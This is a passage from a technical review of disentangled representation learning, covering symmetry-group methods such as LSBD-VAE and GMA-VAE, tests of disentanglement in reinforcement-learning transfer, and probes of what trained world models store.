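Their training method, LSBD-VAE, uses nearly the same formula as part of its loss. The designer provides the group, its decomposition and the matrices, and the network learns only an encoder and decoder that fit them. On three sets of 4,096 pictures, LSBD-VAE scored well when given either labels for a limited number of pairs or 50 random walks of 100 steps each. β-VAE and five other methods that do not use transformations scored poorly. LSBD-VAE has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained on nearly the quantity used to score it, but it also matched or beat those methods on several older metrics, including modularity.

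The Homomorphism Autoencoder of Keurti and colleagues is meant for continuous transformations. Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri (2026) explain in *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* that the agent has a numerical description of each action, which a network learns to convert into a block-diagonal matrix. The model is trained to predict both later pictures and later codes.

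The proof that this recovers the group compares two ways of reaching the same picture. Suppose g₁ followed by g₂ has the same result as the single transformation g₃. If the predictions are correct, the matrix for g₃ must equal the product of the matrices for g₁ and g₂, at least on the codes that occur. The proof therefore requires that the agent can choose any transformation in the group, including combined ones. Keurti and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a strong assumption in practice.

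*Structuring Representations Using Group Invariants* (Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh, NeurIPS 2022) explores the use of quantities that the group leaves unchanged. Rotations, for example, preserve distances, so if the agent takes the same action in two states, the distance between their codes should be the same before and after. A learner can check this without knowing the rotation. The plain code for four columns fails the check because columns 2 and 3 are 1 apart, but a step right from them leads to columns 3 and 0, which are 3 apart. The circular code passes because both distances are √2.

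This check restores the cycles but does not separate the factors. A code in which every entry mixes column and row can still pass, because rotating the whole code changes no distances. A constant code also passes. Dang-Nhu and colleagues place the 2022 paper among methods that usually assume part of the group is known and are not mainly about disentanglement.

| Method | Data | Built in by hand |
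|---|---|---|
| CCI-VAE | Still pictures | Prior with independent entries |
| Forward-VAE | Transitions with action labels | Which entries each action may change |
| Plane rotations | Sequences with action labels | Rotations only, in as few planes as possible |
| LSBD-VAE | Pictures, some with known transformations | Group, decomposition and matrices |
| Homomorphism Autoencoder | Sequences with numerical action descriptions | Number and size of the blocks |

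### Discovering the decomposition by acting

Dang-Nhu and colleagues try to remove the need to know in advance how the group splits, which is the largest item in the last column. Their agent collects transitions, works out which of its actions belong to the same factor, and then trains a code with a separate part for each factor.

**A mixed code.** The first network, A-VAE, has an unrestricted matrix for each action. For a transition from o to o′ under action a, the loss is

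λ‖A_a h(o) − h(o′)‖² + E‖o′ − d(h(o′) + noise)‖²,

where d is the decoder. The noise prevents the encoder from giving all pictures nearly the same code, because the decoder could then not tell them apart. Nothing in the loss favours separate factors, and this first code is usually mixed.

The second step groups the actions by using the matrices to test which ones are related. Two actions count as related if one equals the other combined with one or two repetitions of some available action. For example, "left" followed by two "right" steps is the same as "right", so "left" and "right" belong together. To turn "up" into "right", the agent would need a diagonal move, which it doesn't have, so they are not related.

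The learned matrices are never exact, so the method computes a distance,

d(a, b) = min E‖A_a z − A_uᵐ A_b z‖,

where the minimum runs over all available actions u and m = 1 or 2, and the average over codes z. It also tries the variants with a and b exchanged or the matrices in the other order. On the four-by-four grid with perfect circular codes, the distance between "left" and "right" is 0, and the distance between "up" and "right" is √2, the gap between neighbouring squares. The algorithm starts with each action in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters, until the distance exceeds a threshold. In the experiments the threshold was 0.1, the same as the standard deviation of the noise.

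**A separated code.** The third step trains a new network, GMA-VAE, in which every entry of the code belongs to one cluster of actions. An action's matrix may change only the entries of its own cluster. The matrices have the same kind of blocks as in Forward-VAE, but the network learns which entries belong to each cluster. During training an entry can belong partly to several clusters, and an extra term in the loss gradually pushes it into a single one. When entries were restricted to a single cluster from the start, the network assigned them at random before it had learned anything about the pictures.

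### What the agent's actions must be like

The paper proves that the grouping is correct once the first network has trained well enough, provided the world is finite, the data contain every transition, and three further assumptions hold.

1. Every world state produces a different picture. The paper proves that any code meeting the definition needs this, apart from differences that never affect what the agent observes.
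2. Each action changes only one factor. An agent with a diagonal move, or one that steps right and changes colour at once, does not qualify.
3. Any two actions on the same factor are related in the way the grouping step tests.

The third assumption determines the answer when the data are consistent with more than one. For example, one world is a grid with two columns and three rows, where the agent can step right or up, and another is a ring of six squares, where it can jump three squares or two. The two worlds behave identically because a cycle of six splits into cycles of two and three. The algorithm returns two factors for both.

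The second assumption is the most restrictive. Dang-Nhu and colleagues argue that rival methods also depend on it. They tested two of these methods on pictures of two objects that could turn and swap places, with each action changing one, two or three factors at once. They scored the codes with Painter and colleagues' independence score, which measures whether different factors change separate directions of the code and has a maximum of 1. As the number of factors changed by each action rose from one to two to three, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 to 0.74 for the plane-rotation method and from 0.99 to 0.84 to 0.69 for LSBD-VAE.

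They did not include the Homomorphism Autoencoder in this test, although Keurti and colleagues had used it to separate horizontal from vertical movement when most moves were diagonal. Their agent had a numerical description of each move, which contains more information than an arbitrary label. It therefore remains unclear whether an agent can find the factors when its actions are mixed and it has only labels for them.

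### Results on five sets of pictures

The first two worlds each show a coloured disc on a five-by-five wrap-around grid. In one, the colour cycles through three values. In the other, the agent can rearrange the red, green and blue channels of the picture in any way, and the result of two rearrangements can depend on their order. Two more worlds show photographs of two or three objects side by side, which the agent can turn or rearrange. The fifth, 3DShapes, shows an object in a room and has six factors, including wall colour, object size and viewing angle.

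The grouping step found the correct factors in every run on the grid and object worlds. In harder tests with three or four objects and randomly chosen actions, it still found them consistently when the data contained only two actions per state, far fewer than the proof requires.

The table gives independence scores averaged over five random seeds. Even an untrained network scores between 0.51 and 0.65, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks.

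| Method | Disc, colour cycle | Disc, colour rearrangement | Two objects | Three objects | 3DShapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMA-VAE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSBD-VAE, matrices given | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LSBD-VAE, matrices learned | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Plane rotations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| A-VAE | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
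| β-VAE | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

GMA-VAE did as well as the version of LSBD-VAE that receives the correct matrices. On 3DShapes, A-VAE's mixed code scores a respectable 0.88 for independence but only 0.15 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement measure, on which GMA-VAE scores 1.00.

The comparison still relies on some prior knowledge. For GMA-VAE and rival methods, Dang-Nhu and colleagues set the code length to the minimum that the true group requires, and an agent in an unfamiliar world would not know that minimum. A-VAE, which does not use the group, always had a code of 13 numbers.

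The plane-rotation method can fail to separate factors. If one factor has seven values and another has five, every combination fits on a single circle, like the positions in the grid with three columns and four rows. Each action then uses only one plane and incurs no penalty, even though both factors are encoded in the same two numbers. Dang-Nhu and colleagues found such codes in their runs. The method is also unsuited to rearranging three objects, which takes three dimensions if the matrices must be rotations but only two if they are unrestricted.

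The grouping step does not apply to pictures of a robot arm that turns continuously about two axes, so the researchers supplied the decomposition. GMA-VAE had an average independence score of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for plane rotations and 0.71 for the Homomorphism Autoencoder. However, the Homomorphism Autoencoder, whose code was the least disentangled of the three, had the lowest average error when predicting one step ahead, less than a third of GMA-VAE's.

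### Predicting unfamiliar transitions

Disentanglement mattered more over long sequences and in unfamiliar situations. In the worlds with two and three objects, predictions from the mixed codes were accurate for a few steps and then diverged, and A-VAE's eventually became too large for the computer to represent. Predictions from the separated codes stayed accurate for much longer. LSBD-VAE with the correct matrices added no error as sequences grew longer, because the product of exact matrices is exactly the matrix for the combined move.

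In another test, the training data showed rotations only of whichever object was furthest to the right. The researchers then measured the error for rotations of objects in other positions. For two objects, GMA-VAE's error was 0.000062 on both familiar and unfamiliar transitions. A-VAE's error increased about 750-fold, from 0.000067 on familiar transitions to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The structure of the matrices explains GMA-VAE's success. Turning an object cannot change the entries that store the order of the objects, and the effect of the turn cannot depend on those entries. So what the network learns about an object on the right also applies when that object is on the left. A-VAE has no such restriction, and several rules fit its training data equally well.

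The two networks also differ in code length and number of trainable parameters, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of disentanglement. The plane-rotation method allows a cleaner comparison, because some of its runs on two objects happened to produce separated codes and others produced mixed ones. Errors on familiar transitions were similar for both types of code, around 0.00005. On unfamiliar transitions, the error stayed the same for separated codes but rose to 0.02 for mixed ones.

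Prediction error also helps researchers select a good model without knowing the true factors, which Locatello and colleagues found difficult with still pictures. In the world with two objects, every GMA-VAE model that predicted well had an independence score close to 1. With the plane-rotation method and LSBD-VAE, a few models predicted well even though their codes mixed the factors, but the best predictor was always disentangled. In the grouping step, a few accurate models also produced wrong clusters, so Dang-Nhu and colleagues suggest training several models and using the grouping that most of the best predictors produce.

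### The limits of small worlds

The world with two objects has 70 states and five actions, so it contains only 350 transitions. A table with 350 rows could predict all of them without representing the factors. Accurate prediction of familiar transitions is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the factors. The test with withheld rotations is much stronger, because a table would have no entries for them.

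Knowing the true factors lets researchers find faults that would otherwise be hard to notice. For example, they have found a code that put two factors on one circle, and a rotation that returned to the starting picture with the wrong sign.

But the designers also made these worlds fit the definition. In 3DShapes, object sizes form a cycle, so enlarging an object at its largest size makes it the smallest. Real objects do not behave like this, and a size that stopped at a maximum would break the group structure, much as a wall does. The pictures are also clean, with nothing hiding the objects, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Dang-Nhu and colleagues list the lack of more realistic experiments as a limitation of their work.

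None of these agents had to earn a reward. The task closest to decision-making was using a random forest to predict an action the agent had already taken. An agent that plans many steps ahead would probably benefit from the more stable predictions, but only if the code separates the features the agent needs. Every factor counted equally in these experiments, so the networks were never required to keep some and discard others.

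## Tests of disentangled representations on reinforcement learning tasks

A disentangled representation could help an agent earn more reward, learn from less experience or perform better when its environment changes. Most experiments test the last of these. Gains are hard to attribute to disentanglement because methods that separate factors usually change something else too, such as how much information the representation holds or which signals train the encoder.

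### Transfer to altered scenes

Suppose an agent learns to collect oranges and avoid apples, and during training the oranges are always in blue rooms and the apples in red ones. An encoder trained only on reward may store "orange in a blue room" as a single feature, since that is enough to earn the reward. This feature fails when the oranges move to a red room. If the encoder represents fruit and room separately, the policy can use the fruit and ignore the room.

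Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) built an agent, *DARLA*, around this idea. They first trained a β-VAE to encode images, without using rewards. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its codes with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Finally, they tested the policy in an altered environment with no further training.

One test used DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment. The agent gained a point for each can or balloon it collected and lost a point for each hat or cake. During policy training it saw cans and hats only in a green room, and in the test they appeared in a pink one. The encoder had already seen every object in both rooms. In the other test, an agent learned to reach for an object with a simulated robot arm, and was then tested with new object colours and camera positions, or on the real arm.

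DARLA's median transfer score was about 2.7 times that of agents that learned directly from pixels. DARLA also transferred better than two versions that had the same architecture and images but a different encoder. One used a β-VAE with a low β, and the other used an autoencoder trained to fill in masked parts of the image. The gain therefore did not come just from seeing extra images.

But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of how the code is arranged. For the robot arm, the disentangled encoder was trained with β = 175 and used only 8 of its 32 numbers, while the entangled one was trained with β = 1 and used all 32. A policy that receives fewer details has fewer accidental patterns to rely on, so losing information may have helped by itself.

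Higgins and colleagues also varied β and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and transfer in DeepMind Lab. They measured disentanglement in an unusual way, by training a linear classifier to recognise the room and the object in some combinations and testing it on combinations it had not seen. This is nearly the same problem as the transfer task, so the correlation may only mean that representations that help a classifier generalise also help a policy do so.

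With its encoder frozen, DARLA earned roughly 20% less reward on the original DeepMind Lab task than agents that could adjust their encoders to the task. Letting DARLA adjust its encoder removed the deficit but badly hurt transfer when the learning algorithm was A3C. With DQN, transfer remained very good. Among the agents with frozen encoders, DARLA learned the original task fastest and reached the highest reward, in training curves averaged over 20 random seeds.

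### Thousands of policies for one robot finger

A much larger study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021), found no benefit from disentanglement as such. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues used two tasks in which a robot finger with three joints had to touch a cube or push it to a target. They trained 240 encoders, half β-VAEs and half a variant that learns from pairs of images and tends to disentangle better. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them, with 10 or 20 random seeds per encoder and setting.

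The encoders learned from images with eight cube colours, and the policies from only four of these. The researchers then tested the policies on the other four colours, on colours new to both the encoders and the policies, on a sphere instead of a cube, and on the real robot.

In the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success on the four withheld colours, but none correlated with success on colours the encoder had never seen. A small network also tended to predict the true factors more accurately from the more disentangled codes. To control for this, Träuble and colleagues estimated each policy's expected reward from the five encoders closest in prediction accuracy and subtracted that estimate from the policy's actual reward. The correlation with disentanglement then disappeared.

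The adjustment also weakened the correlation between disentanglement and learning speed. After 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps, Eastwood and Williams's score had a rank correlation with reward of 0.54 among one set of reaching policies and 0.40 among another. The adjustment reduced these to 0.08 and −0.12. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable link between disentanglement and data efficiency, but their tasks did not involve decisions.

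Adjusting for prediction accuracy may remove too much. If separating the factors makes them easier to predict, then disentanglement helps by improving prediction accuracy, and the adjustment hides a real effect. The study shows that disentanglement added nothing when encoders' factors were equally easy to predict, but disentangling may still be a good way to make factors easy to predict.

A different measure predicted generalisation well. The researchers trained small networks to predict the factors from codes for some colours and scored them on other colours. By the end of training, this score had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with reward on colours that were new to the encoder. This measure resembles the one in the DARLA study, which suggests that the earlier correlation also reflected how well predictors generalise.

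The policies were ordinary neural networks, and their training did not particularly encourage them to use separate entries. Träuble and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a penalty that encouraged the policies to rely on few inputs. The penalty improved generalisation, but again with no clear link to disentanglement.

Two features of the task may have limited how much disentanglement could help. The policy received the joint angles directly, so it needed the image mainly to locate the cube. The changes were to colour and shape, which hardly affect how to reach an object. Even when a sphere replaced the cube, every policy tested came within 5 cm of the sphere on average, as long as the colour was familiar.

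### Disentangling while the agent learns

Both studies trained the encoder before the policy. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, train the two together. Their method, TED, adds a classifier that receives two codes and must decide whether they come from consecutive moments. It computes the score

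Σᵢ ( |kᵢzᵢ + kᵢ′zᵢ′ + bᵢ| − (mᵢzᵢ + cᵢ)² ) + constant,

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are entry i of the two codes and the other letters are learned numbers. Each term uses a single entry. An entry that stores only the background colour, which stays the same throughout an episode, is good evidence that two codes come from different episodes. If the entry also mixes in the agent's position, this evidence is less clear, so training favours keeping the two apart.

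The tests used simulated control tasks with distracting colours and two video games with changing levels, each run with five random seeds. After training, the colours or levels changed and the agents continued to learn. Adding TED improved generalisation for all three base algorithms. In some tasks, agents with TED handled the new colours immediately. In others, their reward dropped but recovered faster than that of the other agents. In many tasks, they also outperformed agents trained on both the old and new colours, apparently because so much variety made the task harder to learn.

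The disentanglement scores only partly explain these results. TED raised the score of its base algorithm in all six comparisons, for example from 0.56 to 0.79 on a finger-spinning task. But CURL, which is not designed to separate factors, scored 0.89 on that task, and it scored 0.92 against TED's 0.64 on one version of a pole-balancing task. TED still recovered faster in both cases. The scores also come from the β-VAE metric, which can be high even when each entry of a code mixes several factors.

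In a more direct test, run on only one task, Dunion and colleagues replaced the entry-by-entry classifier with an ordinary linear one. The agent still generalised better than it did without any classifier, but not as well as it did with TED. Some of the gain therefore comes from learning about time, and some probably comes from treating the entries separately.

TED works less well when features are correlated, because requiring entries to be independent then mixes the features, as with height and foot length. If large objects are usually red during training and the right action depends on size, the mixed entry gives the policy misleading information about size when a large object is blue.

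Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, relax the demand. Their method, CMID, asks that each entry give no information about the others once its own previous value and the agent's last action are known:

I(zᵢ ; other entries | previous zᵢ, last action) = 0.

If we know an object's size a moment ago, knowing its colour adds little information about its size now, so the two can have separate entries in the representation even though they are correlated. In theory the condition needs the complete history, but the researchers used one step because longer histories slowed learning.

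CMID was tested on control tasks in which an object's colour was correlated with properties such as joint positions. After the correlation changed, CMID increased reward by an average of 77% over its base algorithm, and it also did better than TED. This is stronger evidence that CMID separates the correlated features than success after a change of background would be, because an agent that merges them should fail this test.

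*Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024), by Batra and Sukhatme, combines a disentangled code with an associative memory that replaces unfamiliar codes with familiar ones. Their agent, ALDA, coped with difficult visual changes without training on artificially altered images, but it is again unclear which component was responsible.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that must infer from recorded data which of several related tasks they face. One agent is a simulated cheetah whose torso length and target speed vary. Training the representation to predict its own later values gave better disentanglement scores than training it to reconstruct data. It also left fewer neurons inactive and made features less correlated, which could help a policy whether or not the representation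 encodes each factor separately.

### Symmetry in the policy network

A designer who knows a symmetry of the environment can build it into the policy instead of relying on the encoder to learn it. Van der Pol and colleagues did this in 2020 with MDP homomorphic networks. They constrained the network's weights to guarantee that when the input is reflected or rotated, the agent's preferred action changes to match. In pole balancing, for example, an agent that prefers to push the cart left in one state will prefer to push it right in the mirror image of that state.

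The equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones on pole balancing, a grid world and the video game Pong. This is evidence that equivariance reduces the data needed for learning, but not that disentanglement does, because the constraint doesn't require the networks to represent different factors in separate parts. The designer also supplied the symmetry, so the agent did not have to discover it.

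### Dividing a pretrained world model's code

CausalDreamer, the method of Jha and colleagues, starts from a world model with 350 million parameters, pretrained on 200 tasks. It re-encodes the model's code into the four groups defined by control and relevance to reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and a reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input. The world model then continues training on the new code. An agent uses it to compare many possible action sequences and choose the one with the highest predicted reward.

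Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes on each of 20 tasks. On their scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 2 with a new background | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| 1 with a new object | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| 3 with a new maze layout | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

The pattern partly fits the method's purpose. A code that keeps reward-relevant features apart should make it easier for the agent to ignore a new background, which does not affect what it should do. When only the background changed, 74% to 79% of the change in the code fell in the groups meant for irrelevant features, compared with about 45% for the corresponding parts of the original code. The method was worse on all three tasks with a new maze layout, which does affect what the agent should do.

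The gain on familiar tasks is fragile because it comes largely from one task, turning an object with a finger. Without that task, the averages are 0.195 and 0.187. To check whether extra training explained the gain, the researchers trained the original model for equally long on its old code. It scored 0.167, but they ran this control on only ten episodes per task and not at all on the altered tasks, where the gains were largest. They report no significance tests. It is also odd that CausalDreamer did three times as well at pushing an unfamiliar banana as at pushing the cube it had trained on (0.222 against 0.072).

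Even a complete version of this control would not rule out that the reward signal, rather than the division into four groups, explains the result, because CausalDreamer's encoder learns from rewards and the original encoder did not. A fairer comparison would re-encode the model's code with the same reward signal but without the four groups. The planner also does not fully use the division, because the part of the world model that predicts reward during planning takes all four groups as input.

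### Separating the agent's effects from the world's

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, separate the causes of a change instead of the features of a state. If an agent pushes a block on a sloping table, the block moves partly because of the push and partly because of gravity. They define the world effect as the change that would be expected if the agent did nothing at this step,

Δz_world = E[z′ | history, no action] − z,

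and the action effect as the rest of the change.

One method adds a second output to an existing world model during training. This output must stay the same when the action taken is swapped for another from the data, and it must differ between situations. A further penalty pushes it to be perpendicular to the rest of the prediction. The method discards the extra output after training, so the agent plans with an ordinary world model.

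The tests add gravity or a constant drift to three standard tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful plans for LeWM, a recent world model, and for the same model trained with DWM.

| Task | LeWM, no added motion | LeWM, added motion | DWM, added motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 94 | 32 | 44 |
| Moving an arm | 82 | 60 | 70.7 |
| Moving between rooms | 94 | 60 | 76.7 |

The gain averaged 13.1 percentage points, and was 10.2 points on another world model, DINO-WM. DWM made no noticeable difference without the added motion, as expected if the gain comes from handling such motion. When gravity changed to values new to the model, DWM succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 30% for LeWM.

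Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more relevant data would help. They mixed in 30% of frames in which the agent did nothing and the block slid by itself, but LeWM's success rate was 30%, no better than before. Two earlier methods for structuring a code, PLSM and NCL, raised success by at most 6 points on any task, so disentanglement in general does not explain the gain. The gain seems to depend on which things a method separates.

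The size of the effect is uncertain. The averages cover three random seeds for the planner, so they capture chance variation in planning but not in training. Dropping the perpendicularity penalty reduced success on block pushing from 44% to 40%, a difference of two attempts in 50. Training also never compares the extra output with what happens when the agent does nothing. It only requires that the output identify the situation and not depend on the action, so the method may help without learning the world effect as defined.

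Better prediction also led only partly to better control. On block pushing, DWM cut the one-step prediction error by 90%, but its success rate was still less than half the rate LeWM achieved without gravity.

### A strong agent without disentanglement

The Representation World Model of Yuan and colleagues learns its code by recovering actions along straight lines instead of by prediction, and it has no objective that separates factors. To plan, the agent draws a line from its current code to the goal's code and carries out the actions recovered along it, without search.

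The method succeeded 98.25% of the time on average over three training seeds, compared with 96.86% for the best rival, INTACT, and 96% for a simpler method that predicts actions directly from the codes for the present and the goal. Many of the rivals' figures come from their own publications rather than matched runs, so small differences mean little.

Comparing versions of the same method is more informative. On block pushing, success fell from 96% to 39% when the researchers stopped training on points along the line but kept the rest of the method, including action prediction from neighbouring observations. The arrangement of the code therefore mattered a great deal, but the useful arrangement was one with straight paths, which would stay straight even if the whole code were rotated and all its entries mixed.

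### The objection from scale

Some of the most capable agents have no disentanglement objective. Jha and colleagues note that the third version of Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and that its successor obtained diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. On ten robot manipulation tasks, Yuan and colleagues report 93% success for their small model and 97% for OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. One could conclude that a large network trained on varied data learns by itself what to ignore, and that disentanglement is a substitute for scale and will soon be unnecessary.

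The robot-finger study supports this conclusion to some extent, since many policies still worked with new colours, with a new shape and on the real robot, whether or not their codes were disentangled. But the success of large models does not show that their codes are entangled, because training might have produced separate factors even though the designers did not require them.

Batra and Sukhatme argue that the effort of collecting data grows exponentially with the number of ways a task can vary. For example, six features with ten values each have a million combinations but only 60 individual values. A policy that can learn about each feature separately may need examples of only those 60 values, not of every combination.

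Some evidence from outside reinforcement learning supports this. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) compares classifiers trained on separated features with classifiers trained on mixed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier on mixed features scored 0.973 with 4,400 examples and 0.917 on a pair of feature values that had never occurred together. The classifier on separated features scored higher in both cases, and its lead was larger for the unseen pair.

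Varied data also does not always produce robust agents. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) took encoders pretrained on large image collections and tested them in altered environments. Only one did well in both sets of tasks, and on simulated control tasks the pretrained encoders did worse than encoders trained from scratch on the task itself. Similarly, extra frames without actions did not help LeWM. However, neither result shows that disentanglement is the remedy, and the pretraining images may have varied in the wrong ways.

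The reply is weakened by the encoder's own need for varied data. DARLA's policy could handle a can in a pink room partly because its encoder had already seen one. Training the encoder on varied images still saves effort when images are easier to collect than experience with rewards, as with a real robot. But it doesn't help with features that appear in none of the images. In the robot-finger study, disentanglement made no difference when the colours were new to the encoder, and CausalDreamer likewise gained nothing in new environments.

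### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would be to train one group of agents on a disentangled code z and another on Mz, where M is a fixed random rotation. The rotation preserves the information in z and the distances between codes, but every entry of Mz mixes the factors. If the agents trained on z learn faster or transfer better, the reason must be that z gives each factor its own entries. The difference may well be small, because a network can undo a rotation in its first layer.

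A second pair of groups could use a nonlinear scrambling that is also reversible but makes the factors hard to read. If only this scrambling harms the agents, they need factors that are easy to read, as the robot-finger study suggests, and giving each factor its own entry is one of several ways to provide them.

Researchers could test the objection from scale by training two models of equal size with equal computation, one with a disentanglement objective and one without, on 1%, 10% and 50% of the possible combinations of features, and testing both on the rest. If the objection is right, the disentangled model's lead should disappear as the training data becomes more varied. The lead could be large at 1% and absent at 50%. Disentanglement would then help only agents trained on limited variety, and the choice to use it would depend on how much variety a designer can provide.

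Such an experiment should report results separately for new combinations of familiar values, new values, and new environments. An average over all three would have hidden CausalDreamer's losses in changed mazes. The experiment would also need several training runs per model, because a lead of a few points over 50 attempts could easily be due to chance.

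## Measurements of what trained world models store

An agent's reward is indirect evidence about its representation, because agents with very different representations can earn the same reward. Researchers can also measure directly which features of the environment a trained model represents and whether its predictions depend on them.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a frozen representation. To test whether a world model of a video game stores the ball's position, they run the model on thousands of frames, record its code for each one, and look up the true positions in the game's memory. They then train the probe to predict position from code and score it on frames they held back. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in position that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average position scores 0, and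 anything worse is negative.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models trained to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. They predicted the paddle's position with an R² above 0.999 in both models, but a probe on the raw pixels did almost as well, so this result is not evidence that the models computed anything. For the ball's position, the pixel probe did worse than guessing the average, so the models had made that variable easier to read.

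A linear probe tests explicitness, not modularity. In the grid code (column + colour, column − colour, row), the column is half the sum of the first two entries, so a linear probe for the column would score 1 even though no entry stores the column alone. A nonlinear probe is even less informative about the code's form, because the probe may itself extract the variable.

A variable can also be readable but unused. For example, the code might contain the background colour even though the network that predicts the next code does not use it. To check for this, Zhang shifted IRIS's internal states along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. However, a large enough shift in any direction would probably disturb the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also does not show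 whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of equal shifts along the ball's, which is slightly better evidence that the model uses what the probes found.

### Task closure and supervision rank

A probe's result shows whether it found a feature, but not why. Vakalis divides the explanation into three parts. Reachability is whether any training signal contains enough information to identify the feature. Admission is whether a probe can recover the feature from the trained code. Assignment is which signal supplied the feature, if several could have.

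Information can enter a world model's code in several ways. An object's colour is visible in every frame, so a model can pick it up by learning to reconstruct images. If an instruction appears only once, at the start, the model has to remember it. Friction is never visible, but a model can infer it from how objects move. A designer can also add a head, a small network that predicts a chosen quantity from the code, and train the code to make that prediction possible.

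Identifying what a code is missing requires a list of what it should contain. For this list, Vakalis uses the task closure, the smallest set of coordinates that is enough to answer a chosen family of questions up to a chosen time ahead. For example, an agent might observe only the height of a weight bobbing on a spring. To predict the height half a second later, the agent also needs the velocity, because the weight passes the midpoint both on its way up and on its way down. The closure for this question therefore has two coordinates, height and velocity. If the only question is how far the weight swings, one coordinate, the amplitude, is enough.

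The supervision rank counts how many independent predictions a training target demands. If L is the list of closure coordinates, Σ_L their covariance matrix and Y = UᵀL the target, then

r = rank(UᵀΣ_L U).

Suppose a puck's coordinates x and y vary independently, each with variance 1.

- The target x + y has rank 1. A code that stores only the sum predicts it perfectly, but cannot tell (2, 3) from (4, 1).
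- The target (x + y, 2x + 2y) has two outputs but still has rank 1, because the second is always twice the first.
- The target (x + y, x − y) has rank 2, and a code that predicts it must contain both coordinates.

In all three cases, training sums the errors into a single number, the loss. This one loss can still train a code to store several features if the predictions are independent. The rank also depends on the data. If the puck only moves along the diagonal x = y, then x − y is always 0, and the rank of the third target drops to 1.

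### Which features enter the code

Vakalis tested these ideas on a world model in the style of DreamerV3. The input images combined a few slowly changing closure coordinates with a distractor that varied much more. A linear formula could recover the coordinates from the images with an R² of about 0.85, so the data contained them. But the model used most of its latent code for the distractor, which mattered more for reconstruction.

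In one experiment, the closure had four coordinates and the model also learned to predict a single value, a fixed linear combination of the four. Its code recovered the full closure with an R² of 0.10, compared with 0.765 when the model had to predict all four coordinates instead. The first code did store part of the combination, which it recovered with an R² of 0.487. If the four coordinates vary equally and independently, a code that captured about half the variance along that combination and none in the other three directions would score 0.12 on the full closure, close to the observed 0.10.

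The two conditions also differed in the design of the head and the form of the target. A cleaner test varied only the number of independent targets, and the number of stored coordinates matched it each time. Raising the weight of a single target did not add a coordinate, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. The same counts appeared when the targets went through the model's value head, as averages over three training runs:

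| Independent targets | Coordinates stored | R² for the full closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

The position of the head also mattered. The model's state has a recurrent memory and a separate code for the current observation. When the head could use both, it made its predictions from the memory, and the observation code never acquired the closure.

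These counts apply only to features that reconstruction and memory do not supply. In a control task where every observation showed the four coordinates clearly, the model stored all four through reconstruction alone. In every matched pair of runs, it earned at least 90% as much reward with a single value target as with the full set. A model trained on one reward can therefore still have a good representation if reconstruction or memory supplies the features that the reward does not.

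A model can also fail to store a feature that is present in the data and useful for prediction. In another environment, each value in one data channel was θ times the previous value plus noise, where θ stayed the same for a whole episode. A single value contains no information about θ, but the average product of neighbouring values does, and a linear formula based on these products recovered θ with an R² of 0.81. Vakalis trained five models to predict the next token, a small unit of data, and did not find θ in any of them.

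The likely reason is that knowing θ would barely have lowered the training loss. The best possible estimate of θ would have lowered the loss on this channel by about 0.043 nats. Averaged over all seven channels, that is about 0.006 nats out of 1.8, or roughly 0.3%. When Vakalis trained one model with a head that had to predict θ, its code recovered θ with an R² of 0.78. A second model instead memorised its training episodes until Vakalis raised the weight of the θ target tenfold. Vakalis calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers one environment. If the result holds more widely, a world model could predict very well without storing a property, such as friction, that an agent may need for planning.

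### Two routes to one variable

Assignment is harder to predict. Vakalis built an environment in which a model could learn a parameter either from individual frames or from how the system responded to known inputs over time. Either route was enough on its own. Vakalis then measured how much the training loss rose when each route was removed, and chose one setting where removing the frames raised it more and another where removing the temporal information did. Vakalis predicted in advance that the code would take the parameter from whichever route raised the loss more when removed.

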